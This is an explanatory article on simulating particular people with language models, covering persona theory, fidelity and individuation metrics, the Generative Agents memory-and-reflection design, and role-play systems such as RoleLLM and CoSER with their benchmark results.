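# Simulating a particular person with a language model: generative agents, role-playing systems and the imitation of personal style

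## What it means to simulate a particular person

A language model can write or act like a particular person if someone gives it a record of that person's past behaviour. The record may include private messages, an interview transcript, survey answers or a log of actions. The real individual is called the target person, and the model's imitation is called a simulacrum. Proposed uses include answering a person's email, standing in for survey respondents, and rehearsing a job interview with a simulacrum of the interviewer.

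McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022) gave an early general definition in *Mimetic Models*. A "mimetic model" learns from one individual's data and simulates what that individual would do in new situations. Their examples include chess engines that play like a particular human player. The ability to respond to new situations distinguishes a mimetic model from a deepfake video, which usually presents a fixed performance, and from a recommender system, which only predicts which items someone will like. The paper also distinguishes the target, who is simulated, from the creator who builds the model, the operator who runs it and the interactor who deals with it. Someone who builds and uses a copy of themselves is the target, creator and operator at once.

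### Prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that developers train on a large body of text to predict what comes next. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, w₁ to wₙ, it computes a probability for every possible next token, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). A program generates everything a chatbot writes by drawing one token from that distribution, adding it to the sequence and repeating the process.

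The prompt is the text a model receives before it starts to write. It can contain instructions ("reply as this person would"), facts, and samples of the target person's writing. Models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text, so a few dozen real messages can shift the output towards their author's style. Prompting with examples in this way does not change the model itself, and the effect lasts only while the examples stay in the input.

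Ten years of messages may not fit in a prompt. Retrieval searches the stored messages and adds only the ones relevant to the present moment. If a friend mentions a holiday in Crete, the search finds old messages about Crete.

Fine-tuning trains the model further on the target person's own material, which changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. Often the builder trains only a small add-on called a LoRA adapter and leaves the original parameters unchanged. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of role-playing systems, compares fine-tuning with prompting. Prompting needs no training and can be used for a new target immediately, but it takes up space in the input. Fine-tuning can be highly effective, but each new target requires data preparation and another round of training. Many systems combine the two methods.

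### Why one model can take on many voices

The training text comes from a great many people, and their wording carries traces of who they are even where nothing in the text names them. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, therefore describe a model fresh from this first training, a base model, as a mixture of speakers. Let c be the conversation so far, u the next utterance, and z the speaker's unstated condition: character, beliefs, mood, goals. With a sum in place of their integral, the account reads:

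p(u | c) = Σ p(u | c, z) · p(z | c), summed over all z

Here p(z | c) is the probability of each kind of speaker z given the conversation c, and p(u | c, z) is the probability that such a speaker would produce the utterance u. After only a "hello", p(z | c) is spread over almost every kind of speaker. After forty messages from a Glasgow plumber, most of the probability is on speakers who write much as he does. Real models approximate this formula, which describes an ideal case where the training text represents human conversation fairly and training has run to completion.

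A short list of traits such as "woman, 34, teacher, introverted" fits a very large number of people, so two runs from the same list may produce a happily married woman and a woman who has sworn off marriage. Kang and colleagues do not count this as a model error, since the list did not describe only one person. Their remedy is to add each trait the model invents to the input, or to start from a long life story or samples of the person's own dialogue.

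Most people only use models that a second stage of training has turned into assistants. Kang and colleagues argue that this stage rewards a single consistent voice, so the personality in z no longer responds much to the context. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the first stage as teaching a model to simulate many characters, and the later stage as bringing out and refining one of them, the Assistant. Asking a commercial chatbot to be the plumber therefore works against its training to be the Assistant.

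### The model and the simulacrum

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) distinguishes a simulator from its simulacra, and much of this vocabulary depends on that distinction. The simulator is the model together with the sampling loop and the user interface, and the simulacra are the characters that appear when it runs. A simulacrum can appear to have beliefs and aims because it plays a character who has them, but on the paper's account the simulator has none.

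They compare the system to an improvising performer, since it has not studied one fixed part in advance. The game of twenty questions shows the difference. A human player thinks of an object and keeps to it. A chatbot can produce answers that agree with its earlier answers without any object having been settled. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then has it generate that reply again, it may name something else that fits equally well. (A system that wrote its choice into hidden notes would behave differently, as the paper concedes.)

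A language model's copy of a real person can invent details that are missing from the person's record. Suppose a plumber's record never mentions his first dog. If asked for the dog's name, the copy will probably make one up, and it may give a different name on a second run. Saving the first answer in a memory store would make the copy consistent, but the name would still be invented.

Shanahan and colleagues confined their account to base models and warned that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding preferred outputs, might blur the line between simulator and simulacrum. In its *persona selection model* post, Anthropic is confident that personas are an important part of assistant behaviour, but less confident that they explain all of it. If a copy of the plumber declines a risky bet, the caution may be his or the model's. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, treat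 a character's behaviour as the joint product of the assigned persona and the model's default tendencies, and they compare each action with what the model produces without the persona.

### Three kinds of target

Chen and colleagues divide the targets of role play into demographic groups, established characters and individuals. A demographic target is a type, such as "a retired nurse in Ohio". No single person's answer is the right one, so a tester can only check whether many such simulations vary as real retired nurses do. In *AI YOU Town*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) name stereotype and caricature as the main dangers.

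An established character may be a fictional character or a famous person, such as Hermione Granger, Socrates or a film star. The model has probably learned a good deal about such a figure in training, and the main risk is that it fills gaps with plausible inventions. RoleLLM, a framework for making models speak as named characters, simulates figures of this kind. The facts about a fictional character all come from the source text, so the model can't be factually wrong about details the text leaves open.

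The training text is likely to contain little or nothing about a private individual, so the record has to supply what is particular to that person. But there is a fact about what they would say, and a researcher can often ask them. People also change, as Lin and colleagues stress, so last year's record may describe someone who has since moved house, changed jobs or changed their mind.

Data about an individual can also be used to adapt a tool to that person rather than to imitate them. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) distinguish "personalized" agents, which are tools adapted to a user, from "personal" agents, which replicate the user in conversation. In *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction between personalization, where the persona is the user's, and role play, where it is the model's. The same email archive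 could be used to build either a personalized or a personal agent. An assistant that has learned its user's preference for short answers still speaks as an assistant, and the user may want it to spell better than they do. A digital twin, an agent built from one individual's data to answer or act as that individual would, should instead reproduce that person's spelling mistakes.

### Four things to copy

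Likeness to a person has several parts, and researchers divide them differently. Du, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TwinVoice*, separate what people say from how they say it. Opinions, memory and reasoning fall on the first side; vocabulary, tone and sentence form fall on the second. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, puts values and style together as dispositions and keeps memory apart. For comparing tests it helps to distinguish four things:

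- style, the recurring ways in which a person expresses things, such as words, punctuation, sentence form and rhythm;
- personal knowledge, the facts of their life and of the people around them;
- attitudes, what they think and say they think;
- choices, what they actually do when something has to be decided.

In an invented example, Bridget, a veterinary nurse, thinks office collections are a racket and says so in any survey, but she pays every time. A colleague asks whether she is coming to Tom's leaving drinks on Friday and will put £20 towards his present. Bridget's mother has a hospital scan that day, so she writes, "cant fri, mums scan. il do the 20 tho". One simulation of her replies, "yeh il be there fri. not doing the 20 tho, its a racket". This matches her style and her attitude to collections, but it omits the scan and gets both decisions wrong. Another replies, "Unfortunately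 I can't make Friday, as my mother has a scan. I'm happy to contribute £20." It includes the scan and gets both decisions right, but none of her colleagues would think she wrote it.

A stranger who had seen only a few of Bridget's old messages would probably prefer the first copy, but her sister would reject it at once.

### Believability, fidelity and individuation

Behaviour is believable to the extent that an observer finds it plausible for some person or character. Computing took the term from the arts. Mateas (1999), in *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents*, describes work at Carnegie Mellon University on characters for interactive stories. He explains that a believable character seems lifelike and lets the audience suspend disbelief, but does not have to be realistic, as with Bugs Bunny. *Generative Agents* (2023), which populated a simulated town with characters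 run by a language model, also aimed for believable behaviour. Believability is a sensible standard for a story or a game. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, object to using it as the only check on simulations meant to inform social science, because a judge's sense of plausibility is subjective and does not replace comparison with real-world data.

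Fidelity is how closely a simulacrum matches what the target person says or does. Measuring it requires something from the target to compare with, such as a held-back message, a survey answer or a recorded decision. Another way to measure likeness is to ask a judge to tell the person from the copy. Brunet defines the judge's advantage in a two-way choice as |2 × accuracy − 1| and indiscernibility as one minus that advantage. A judge who is right half the time gives a score of 1, and one who is right three times in four gives 0.5. A judge who is always wrong gives 0, because such a judge can still tell the two apart. The score depends on the judge and the procedure as well as the copy, and Brunet describes a stranger, a colleague and a spouse as "different instruments".

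A copy can score well on fidelity without capturing anything particular to its target. If nearly everyone in a sample likes dogs, a copy that likes dogs will match nearly everyone. Individuation is how much better a copy matches its target than it matches other people or a generic answer. A researcher can test for it by comparing how well the copy's answers match the target's with how well they match everyone else's.

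*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures that show why this needs its own test. Accuracy is one minus the average distance between a person's answer and their copy's, with distance expressed as a share of the scale's range. Correlation measures whether people who answer higher than others have copies that also answer higher. Suppose four people answer 3, 4, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Three invented sets of copies would score as follows.

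| Copies' answers | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.92 | undefined, as the copies do not differ |
| 5, 4, 4, 3 | 0.83 | −1 |
| 5, 6, 6, 7 | 0.67 | +1 |

The least accurate set ranks the four people correctly but places each of them two points too high, while the most accurate set contains no information about how they differ from one another. Peng and colleagues also warn that some studies compute correlation across questions within one person. This correlation can be high merely because some questions get high answers from everyone.

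### Two reference levels for any score

A 72% match between a copy's answers and a person's means little by itself, because people do not always give the same answers twice. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked participants the same questions again two weeks later and used the agreement between the two rounds, called retest consistency, as a benchmark. Retest consistency is below 100% because measurement is imperfect, people are unsure of some answers, and opinions change.

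The other reference level is the most-common-answer baseline, which is the accuracy of predicting the sample's most frequent answer for everyone. This baseline does not distinguish among individuals, so only a score above it can be some evidence that the personal data helped.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the copy scores 72%, the baseline scores 66% and retest consistency is 90%. Dividing by retest consistency gives 80% for the copy and 73% for the baseline, so the copy's 80% is less impressive than it sounds. The copy has covered 6 of the 24 points between the baseline and retest consistency, or a quarter.

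Retest consistency is a reference level rather than a strict ceiling, because a copy can match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them. If someone answers yes to a question 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, two of their answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while a copy that always answers yes matches any one of them with probability 0.80. The copy scores higher because it leaves out the person's variation. Brunet argues that over long periods a copy should reproduce the whole spread of responses a person might give, which this copy does not do.

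Since free text has no most frequent answer, the nearest equivalents are a reply from the same model without any personal data and a real reply by somebody else. Instead of a retest, a researcher can measure how much the target's own messages differ from one another.

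## Generative agents: memory, reflection and planning

A simulacrum that runs for days must keep track of what has happened to it. *Generative Agents* describes an influential design for this, which researchers at Stanford and Google tested on 25 invented characters in early 2023. They ran the characters for two days of game time in Smallville, a small town in the style of the computer game The Sims. Each character was a generative agent, a language model joined to a store of memories and to routines for reflecting and planning. The model was gpt-3.5-turbo, because access to GPT-4 was still by invitation. The paper notes that phrases such as "the agent decides" are shorthand and do not imply real agency.

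The researchers wrote one paragraph about each character. John Lin's paragraph describes him as a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people, lives with his wife Mei and their son Eddy, and knows some of the neighbours. A program split the paragraph at its semicolons and stored each phrase as one of John's first memories. The model generated the rest of his life as the simulation ran.

### The memory stream and the retrieval score

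The memory stream is a list, in ordinary sentences, of what an agent has perceived, done, concluded or planned. Each entry includes its text, when it was created and when the program last retrieved it. The simplest entries are observations, for example that the refrigerator is empty.

A full stream did not fit into the model's input, and even if it had, the mass of irrelevant entries could have distracted the model. Summarising everything worked badly too. When the researchers asked Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café, what she was passionate about, a summary of all her experiences produced a vague reply about collaborations and cleanliness. With a selection of relevant memories, the reply was about making people feel welcome and planning events. The program therefore scores every memory against the present situation and passes on the highest-scoring ones that fit:

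score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

The researchers set all three weights α to 1. The components work as follows:

- Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory. It takes about 138 hours, or nearly six days, to fall by half.
- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10. When a memory enters the stream, the program asks the language model to rate it, giving tooth-brushing as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10.
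- Relevance compares the memory with a query that describes the present situation. The program turns both texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and takes the cosine of the angle between them. The closer the cosine is to 1, the more alike the two texts are.

The raw numbers are on different scales, so the program first rescales each component to run from 0 to 1 across all the memories, subtracting the lowest value and dividing by the range.

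In this example with invented numbers, a colleague asks a generative agent of Bridget, the veterinary nurse, about Tom's leaving drinks on Friday. The prompt has room for only two of three candidate memories.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Rescaled and added | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's drinks are on Friday at the Crown | 24 | 0.887 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.77 + 0.25 + 1.00 | 2.02 |
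| Mum has a hospital scan on Friday | 120 | 0.548 | 9 | 0.38 | 0.00 + 1.00 + 0.40 | 1.40 |
| Bridget had toast for breakfast | 2 | 0.990 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 + 0.00 + 0.00 | 1.00 |

The drinks and the scan go into the prompt, and the model can infer that Bridget is busy. If the model had rated the scan 2, as a routine appointment, the scan's score would have dropped to 0.90 and the toast would have replaced it in the prompt. The agent would then probably have accepted the invitation.

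Rescaling also makes each score depend on the other memories in the stream. In a two-day run, raw recency can't fall below 0.79, but rescaling stretches the values over the full range from 0 to 1. Each retrieval restarts the recency decay, so a memory that the program has used once becomes easier to retrieve again.

### Reflection

An agent with only observations generalises poorly. The researchers asked Klaus Mueller, a simulated student, which acquaintance he would choose to spend an hour with. Using only observations, the model picked Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour whom Klaus met often but only in passing.

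Reflections are a second kind of memory, which the model writes by drawing conclusions from earlier entries. The program adds up the importance ratings of the latest events and starts a round of reflection when the sum passes 150. The agents in Smallville reflected two or three times a day.

The program then prompts the model with the agent's 100 most recent memories for the three most salient high-level questions that those memories could answer. It retrieves the memories relevant to each question, and from these the model writes five insights, each of which must cite the numbered entries that support it. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification. The program stores the insights in the memory stream with pointers to their evidence. Later reflections can build on earlier ones, which forms a tree with observations at the bottom and increasingly abstract statements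 above them. With reflections available, Klaus chose Maria, who also does research.

### Making and revising plans

Without a plan, the model generates whatever action fits the current moment. When prompted with Klaus's background and the time of day, it had him eat lunch at 12, again at 12:30 and again at 1.

Planning starts from a short description of the agent. The program retrieves memories about the agent's core characteristics, current occupation and feelings about recent progress, has the model summarize them, and adds the agent's name, age and traits. It then gives the model this description and a summary of the previous day, and asks for a rough plan for today. The plan has five to eight parts, each with a place, a starting time and a duration. The model then divides these into hour-long pieces and the hours into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. It does this only for the near future, because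 later parts of the day are likely to change. Plans also go into the memory stream, where the program can retrieve them along with observations and reflections.

At each time step the program adds nearby events to the agent's memory and asks the model whether the agent should carry on or react. In one example, John sees Eddy walking in the garden. The program searches John's memories for his relationship with Eddy and for what Eddy is doing, and the model suggests that John ask Eddy about his music composition. The program then rewrites John's plan from that moment on. If the reaction is a conversation, the model writes it one turn at a time, using each speaker's memories of the other.

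### The believability study

At the end of the two days, the researchers asked the agents 25 questions in five categories: self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. For example, they asked an agent to introduce itself, to say who was running for mayor, to describe its plans for a given hour, to say what it would do if its breakfast were burning, and to choose a suitable birthday present for an acquaintance.

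The researchers compared the full design with three ablations, versions with components removed. They also paid a different crowdworker for each agent to watch a replay of its life, read its memory stream and answer questions in its voice. One hundred other people, recruited online, then each watched the replay of one agent and ranked the five answers to one question from each category, from most to least believable. The researchers turned the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, which extends the Elo chess rating system to contests with more than two entrants.

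| Source of the answers | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No observation, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

All pairs differed significantly except the bottom two. If the researchers kept TrueSkill's default settings, these ratings imply that the full design would beat the version without reflection about 69% of the time and the version without any memory about 93% of the time. The paper also gives the second gap as more than eight standard deviations, but it calculates that figure from the uncertainty of the ratings, which shrinks as judges make more comparisons, so the figure doesn't measure how different the answers were.

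The researchers removed reflection first, then planning, then observation, so the study measures what planning adds only for agents without reflections. The reduced versions also answered questions about a simulation run with the full design, which probably made the differences smaller than separate simulations would have. The researchers intended the crowdworkers' answers as a minimum standard, and had four of the 25 sets rewritten because they failed a basic quality check.

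In a second evaluation, the researchers studied the town as a whole. At the start, only Isabella's memory contained her plan for a Valentine's Day party, and only Sam Moore's contained his candidacy for mayor. Two days later, 13 agents knew of the party and 8 knew of the candidacy, and the researchers traced each case to a conversation in the agent's memory. The share of pairs who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74. Five of the twelve invited agents came to the party. Of the other seven, three cited a conflicting commitment and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. The simulation took several days to run and cost thousands of dollars.

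### Errors in Smallville

The agents sometimes failed to retrieve relevant memories. Rajiv Patel had heard about Sam's candidacy, but when asked about it he said he had not been following the election closely. Tom retrieved his plan to discuss the election at Isabella's party but not the conversation in which he had heard about the party, so he was unsure whether the party was happening even though he knew what he would do there.

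Agents rarely made up whole events, but they embellished real ones. Isabella correctly said that Sam was standing for mayor, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, although nobody had told her about one. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, a detail that came from the model's knowledge of the 18th-century economist. A simulation of a real person who shares a famous name could mix in facts about the famous person in the same way.

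The agents also spoke too formally. Mei often opened conversations with her husband with a formal greeting and closed them by telling him it had been good to talk. The researchers suspected that instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests, caused this formality and also made the agents too cooperative. Isabella rarely turned down other agents' ideas for her party, including a Shakespeare reading that did not fit her interests, and she later said she was very interested in literature. This would be a serious fault in a digital twin, because a few days of polite conversation could replace the target person's tastes with other people's.

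### Believable, but faithful to whom?

The Smallville agents began as short descriptions of invented people, and judges ranked the agents' answers for believability. The study therefore doesn't test how faithfully an agent can imitate a real person. There is no real John Lin to compare the answers with, and the crowdworker who answered for him was imitating him too. A plausible embellishment could even raise an answer's rank.

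A class exercise from Stanford's *CS 222*, a course on AI agents and simulations, comes a little closer to testing accuracy, though it only checks an agent against a fictional record. Students program the three retrieval scores, load the memories of Matthew Jacobs, a man invented with ChatGPT, and ask his agent factual and reflective questions. For full marks on retrieval, 80% of the memories retrieved for each question must match a reference list.

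### What has changed since 2023

Several newer simulations reuse this scoring with changes. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) keeps the importance ratings and weighted retrieval, and adds training on preferences between possible outputs. Mesa-LLM's *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, part of an open simulation toolkit, uses the same decay factor and rescaling but has no relevance term yet. Without that term, Bridget's three memories would score 1.02, 1.00 and 1.00, and the toast would tie with the scan.

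Reflection has become more selective. *CityReal* (2026), a simulation of city life, runs it at the end of each simulated day. The model proposes up to four reflections, each with its evidence and the context where it applies. The program merges a proposal with an existing reflection if they agree, adds at most three new ones a day, and keeps no more than 100 per agent. One reason for this care is that a mistaken reflection can influence later ones. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this self-reinforcing error and warns that it does more damage the longer an agent runs. Requiring evidence, as Smallville's prompt already did, lets people check a reflection, but the evidence may be unrepresentative. A model could conclude from three records of Bridget paying into office collections that she likes them, even though she thinks they are a racket.

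Agents have also been given more starting material. In *MemoryForge* (2026), a model writes a whole life history for a persona, from summaries of life periods down to detailed single events. This gives an invented character more to draw on than a one-paragraph description, but it would add many more invented details to a simulation of a real person.

*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) counts the 2023 design among three foundational systems for agent memory, but argues that compressing memories often matters more than accumulating them.

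### Filling the memory with a real person's record

Park and colleagues, including five of the six people behind Smallville, adapted the design to simulate 1,052 real people. In their first version, which ran on GPT-4o, the memory stream held each participant's interview or survey answers instead of simulated events. For reflection, the model read this record four times, as a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer, and wrote up to 20 notes in each role. The program saved these notes once. For each survey question, the model chose the most suitable of the four experts, and the program added all of that expert's notes to the prompt.

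This version hardly needed the weighted score, because the whole interview went into the prompt with the notes. Answering a survey doesn't require a plan for the day either. When the team rebuilt the agents with Claude Opus 5.5, they also dropped the expert notes, because the notes made no difference to performance. A current model can answer a set of survey questions directly from the transcript of a two-hour interview.

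Years of private messages may still need retrieval, and the 2023 formula then causes problems that did not arise in Smallville. The model rates each memory's importance, and it may give a low rating to something that matters a great deal to the target person. The formula measures recency from the last retrieval, so an opinion the person gave up years ago can score as recent if the program has just used it. Deleting old entries does not easily solve this. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) points out that forgetting by age alone discards old information that an agent still needs, and also warns that an agent that never forgets puts privacy at risk.

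## Role-playing systems and the imitation of characters' speech

The agents in Smallville had separate memories but much the same polite voice. Another line of work, which also developed in 2023, concentrates on the voice. Researchers mostly use characters from films and books, whose lines are public and whose manner many people recognise. *RoleLLM* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure that uses film and television scripts to produce a small open model that can speak as any of 100 characters.

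### The four stages of RoleLLM

The team built character profiles from 916 English and 24 Chinese scripts, choosing 95 English and 5 Chinese characters. Most are fictional, such as Shrek and Sherlock Holmes, and a few are real people, such as Stephen Hawking as portrayed in the film *The Theory of Everything*. GPT-4 helped select them by rating how recognisable each character was from their words alone, and a catchphrase counted in the character's favour. Annotators also checked that GPT-4 already knew each character well. Each profile contains a description, catchphrases and the character's dialogue from the script. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions and catchphrases for most characters, and the researchers verified them.

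The Context-Instruct stage turns a profile into questions and answers about the character's life. A program cuts the profile into segments, and GPT-3.5 writes questions addressed to the character, answers in the character's voice, and a confidence rating with a reason. For questions drawn from the script, the rating measures completeness, so "Why are you angry about Spider-Man's behavior?" fails because it doesn't say which behaviour. For questions drawn from the description alone, the rating measures factual basis, so a question to Iron Man about his life on Krypton, Superman's planet, fails. From at least 400 candidates per character, the program drops the 30% with low confidence and then removes about two thirds of the rest because they resemble other questions.

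RoleGPT is GPT-4 with a prompt that contains the character's name, description and catchphrases, along with instructions to imitate the character's speech and not to be wordy, formal or too polite. A keyword search finds the five most relevant exchanges in the script, and the program inserts them as if they were earlier turns of the conversation. When GPT-4 compared three versions of the prompt, it ranked this one first 63.3% of the time, against 29.8% for the version with examples pasted in as one block and 9.3% for the version with no examples. RoleGPT then answered general instructions in the characters' voices, using a pool of 1,500 in English and 1,479 in Chinese.

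**RoCIT** (role-conditioned instruction tuning) fine-tunes an open model on the output of the two previous stages. The researchers trained LoRA adapters for LLaMA-7B, producing RoleLLaMA, and for the Chinese model ChatGLM2-6B, producing RoleGLM.

One training example uses Hannibal Lecter, the cannibal psychiatrist. It opens with his name, description and catchphrases, followed by the task of counting the items in a list of an apple, a banana and a cherry. In the target answer, Lecter begins "Three, my dear" and then admires the "charming little selection of fruits". Training adjusts the model only towards producing the answer, with everything before it as context. A user can later switch characters by replacing the description at the top.

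### RoleBench and the main results

The resulting dataset, RoleBench, has 168,093 samples. Of these, 147,609 are in-character answers to general instructions and 20,484 are questions and answers about particular characters. The researchers used part of the dataset for training and part for testing.

Their main automatic measure is Rouge-L, which counts words that two texts share in the same order. In its usual balanced form, if the reference has m words, the model's answer has n, and the longest shared sequence has L (gaps are allowed), then

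Rouge-L = 2L / (m + n)

RoleBench applies it to three kinds of reference: an in-character answer by RoleGPT for style, the plain answer from the dataset that supplied the instruction for general correctness, and the answer generated by Context-Instruct for role knowledge. The scores below, out of 100, are for familiar characters and new instructions.

| Model | Style | Correctness | Role knowledge | Average |
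|---|---|---|---|---|
| *English* | | | | |
| RoleGPT | 57.6 | 53.2 | 32.3 | 47.7 |
| Character.AI, a commercial role-play service | 41.9 | 45.7 | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| RoleLLaMA-7B | 32.9 | 37.6 | 38.1 | 36.2 |
| LLaMA-7B without fine-tuning | 12.9 | 12.3 | 25.5 | 16.9 |
| *Chinese* | | | | |
| RoleGLM | 50.5 | 52.6 | 34.1 | 45.7 |
| RoleGPT | 53.7 | 57.5 | 24.8 | 45.3 |
| ChatGLM2 without fine-tuning | 39.4 | 50.6 | 31.0 | 40.3 |

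The team also had GPT-4 and three graduate students compare each model's answers with RoleGPT's. GPT-4 preferred RoleLLaMA in 55.8% of cases, and the students preferred it in 52.0%. GPT-4 preferred RoleGLM in only 36.4% of cases, while the students preferred it in 52.4%.

To test RoleLLaMA on unseen roles, the researchers trained it on 80 English characters and tested it on 10 others. It still scored 41.3 for style, about twice the 20.8 of Vicuna, a general chat model. Its score for role knowledge fell to 25.7, about the same as models without any role-play training. RoleLLaMA had learned to imitate a character's manner from a description and some catchphrases, but it needed another source for the facts of the character's life.

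### What the RoleBench scores measure

RoleGPT generated the reference answers used to score style. It produced six answers for each character and instruction, of which five became references and the sixth was scored as RoleGPT's own. RoleGPT's style score of 57.6 therefore measures how closely GPT-4's answers resemble one another, and RoleLLaMA's 32.9 measures resemblance to GPT-4's portrayal of the character, not to the script. This probably explains why the judges rated RoleLLaMA level with RoleGPT or slightly ahead, although it scored 25 points lower on style.

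The role knowledge test has a different weakness. The team took its questions from those that Context-Instruct had filtered out, most of them because they resembled other questions. The team chose the least similar of these, but the score still mainly shows whether fine-tuning stored facts that the training data contained.

Word overlap also measures content and style together. Bridget, the invented veterinary nurse, wrote "cant fri, mums scan. il do the 20 tho". Three possible imitations score as follows when punctuation and capitals are ignored.

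| Imitation | Words shared in order | Rouge-L |
|---|---|---|
| I can't do Friday because of Mum's scan. I'll do the 20 though. | 6 | 0.55 |
| yeh il be there fri. not doing the 20 tho, its a racket | 4 | 0.36 |
| Unfortunately I can't make Friday, as my mother has a scan. I'm happy to contribute £20. | 3 | 0.24 |

The top reply has the right content but hardly any of her spelling. The second sounds like her but gets both decisions wrong, and it still scores higher than the third, which gets both right. These numbers don't show which replies are in her style. Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, uses features that depend less on the topic.

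A model acting as judge avoids this problem but introduces its own biases. The prompt for the GPT-4 judge included the line "The more distinctive the speaking style, the better" and also called for as much role knowledge as possible. An imitation of a film pirate that uses "savvy" in every sentence should therefore score well, even if the character in the film says it only occasionally.

The results are even harder to interpret because the team chose famous characters that GPT-4 already knew. RoleGPT still got some details wrong. In one of the unselected sample answers, its Stephen Hawking says he never met Einstein because their lives did not overlap, but Hawking was 13 when Einstein died. In another example, its Jack Sparrow says he treasures his compass partly because it once belonged to Captain Jack Sparrow, as if that were someone else.

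### Real quotations and real dialogue

Later researchers returned to using the actual words of people and characters. For *A Multi-Task Role-Playing Agent Capable of Imitating Character Linguistic Styles*, Chen, Si and colleagues (2024) collected three to ten quotations from each of 485 figures, including the philosopher Mencius and the entrepreneur Lei Jun. They added 947 figures without quotations and paired each with a similar person who had some. Their system, StyleRPA, is a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model that reasons about the style of the quotations before writing. It handles seven tasks, including conversation, stories and product descriptions, all in Chinese.

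GPT-4o judged the results by comparing them with the quotations. StyleRPA beat GPT-4o's own imitations in 52.2% of comparisons on new tasks, 44.0% of those in conversation, and 48.2% of those involving ten people who were not in its training data. In a smaller test, its win rate fell from 53.5% to 33.6% without the quotations. This is decent evidence that samples of a person's words help a model imitate their style better than a description alone. But GPT-4o also wrote the training answers, so the system learned from the same model that judged it. The quotations were famous sayings rather than ordinary speech, and the researchers had removed those that expressed personal opinions, which a copy of a person should normally include.

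Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoSER*, took a larger step towards authentic references. They extracted 29,798 conversations from 771 well-known books, with speech from the original text and with thoughts and actions that a model sometimes had to infer. In their test, the model receives a scene, the characters' profiles and their motives, and plays each character in turn for up to 20 turns. GPT-4o then reads the result beside the original conversation, lists flaws and gives each a severity from 1 to 5:

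score = 100 − 5 × (sum of severities) + 1.5 × (number of turns)

The last term compensates for longer conversations, which contain more flaws. A 16-turn scene with severities adding up to 12 would score 100 − 60 + 24 = 64. The judge scores four qualities separately: human-likeness, fidelity to the character, storyline quality and consistency with the original. *ACTOR* (2026), a later paper that uses the same test, gives an example of a small model's failures. A character called Tommaso addresses himself by name, and then he and his partner repeatedly describe nearly the same handshake instead of discussing the dome they are meant to be designing.

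The *CoSER* team also fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on the book dialogue and had people rate seven models.

| Model | GPT-4o judge, average score | Human rating out of 10 | Human win rate against the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSER-70B | 59.06 | 6.78 | 86.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.22 | 6.20 | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 59.95 | 4.97 | 47.2% |

As a judge, GPT-4o ranked itself first, while people clearly preferred CoSER-70B. *CoSER* suggests that GPT-4o may favour its own kind of writing. The paper also measured how often each scoring method agreed with people about which model had done better. The GPT-4o judge agreed 68.6% of the time, and Rouge-L, which measures word overlap with the author's real dialogue, agreed 72.0% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, reached 77.5% as a judge. Although Rouge-L can help rank whole models, it still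 can't separate style from content in a single reply.

These results also cast doubt on one of RoleLLM's findings. LLaMA's average score dropped from 16.9 to 8.1 when it was trained directly on script dialogue, which RoleLLM attributes to noise in the scripts. Noise may explain part of the drop, but a model that had learned to talk like a film script would also score lower against references that GPT had written in the style of a chatbot's answer. People liked CoSER-70B best, and it was trained on authentic dialogue with the scene and motives supplied.

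People and model judges can disagree about whether a reply should role-play at all. *JudgeProfile* (2026) includes a case in which a user greets Obi-Wan Kenobi. One reply stays in character, and the other explains that it comes from an AI. All six people who chose a winner preferred the in-character reply, but 12 of 21 model judges preferred the other. This is only one case, but it is consistent with the assistant training that most of these judges have had.

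### Taking away the fame

Famous characters remain a problem even when the dialogue is real. *CoSER* draws on the most popular books on the reading site Goodreads, and a language model was probably trained on many of them, or at least on much discussion of them. Holding a book out of fine-tuning does not remove it from that earlier training.

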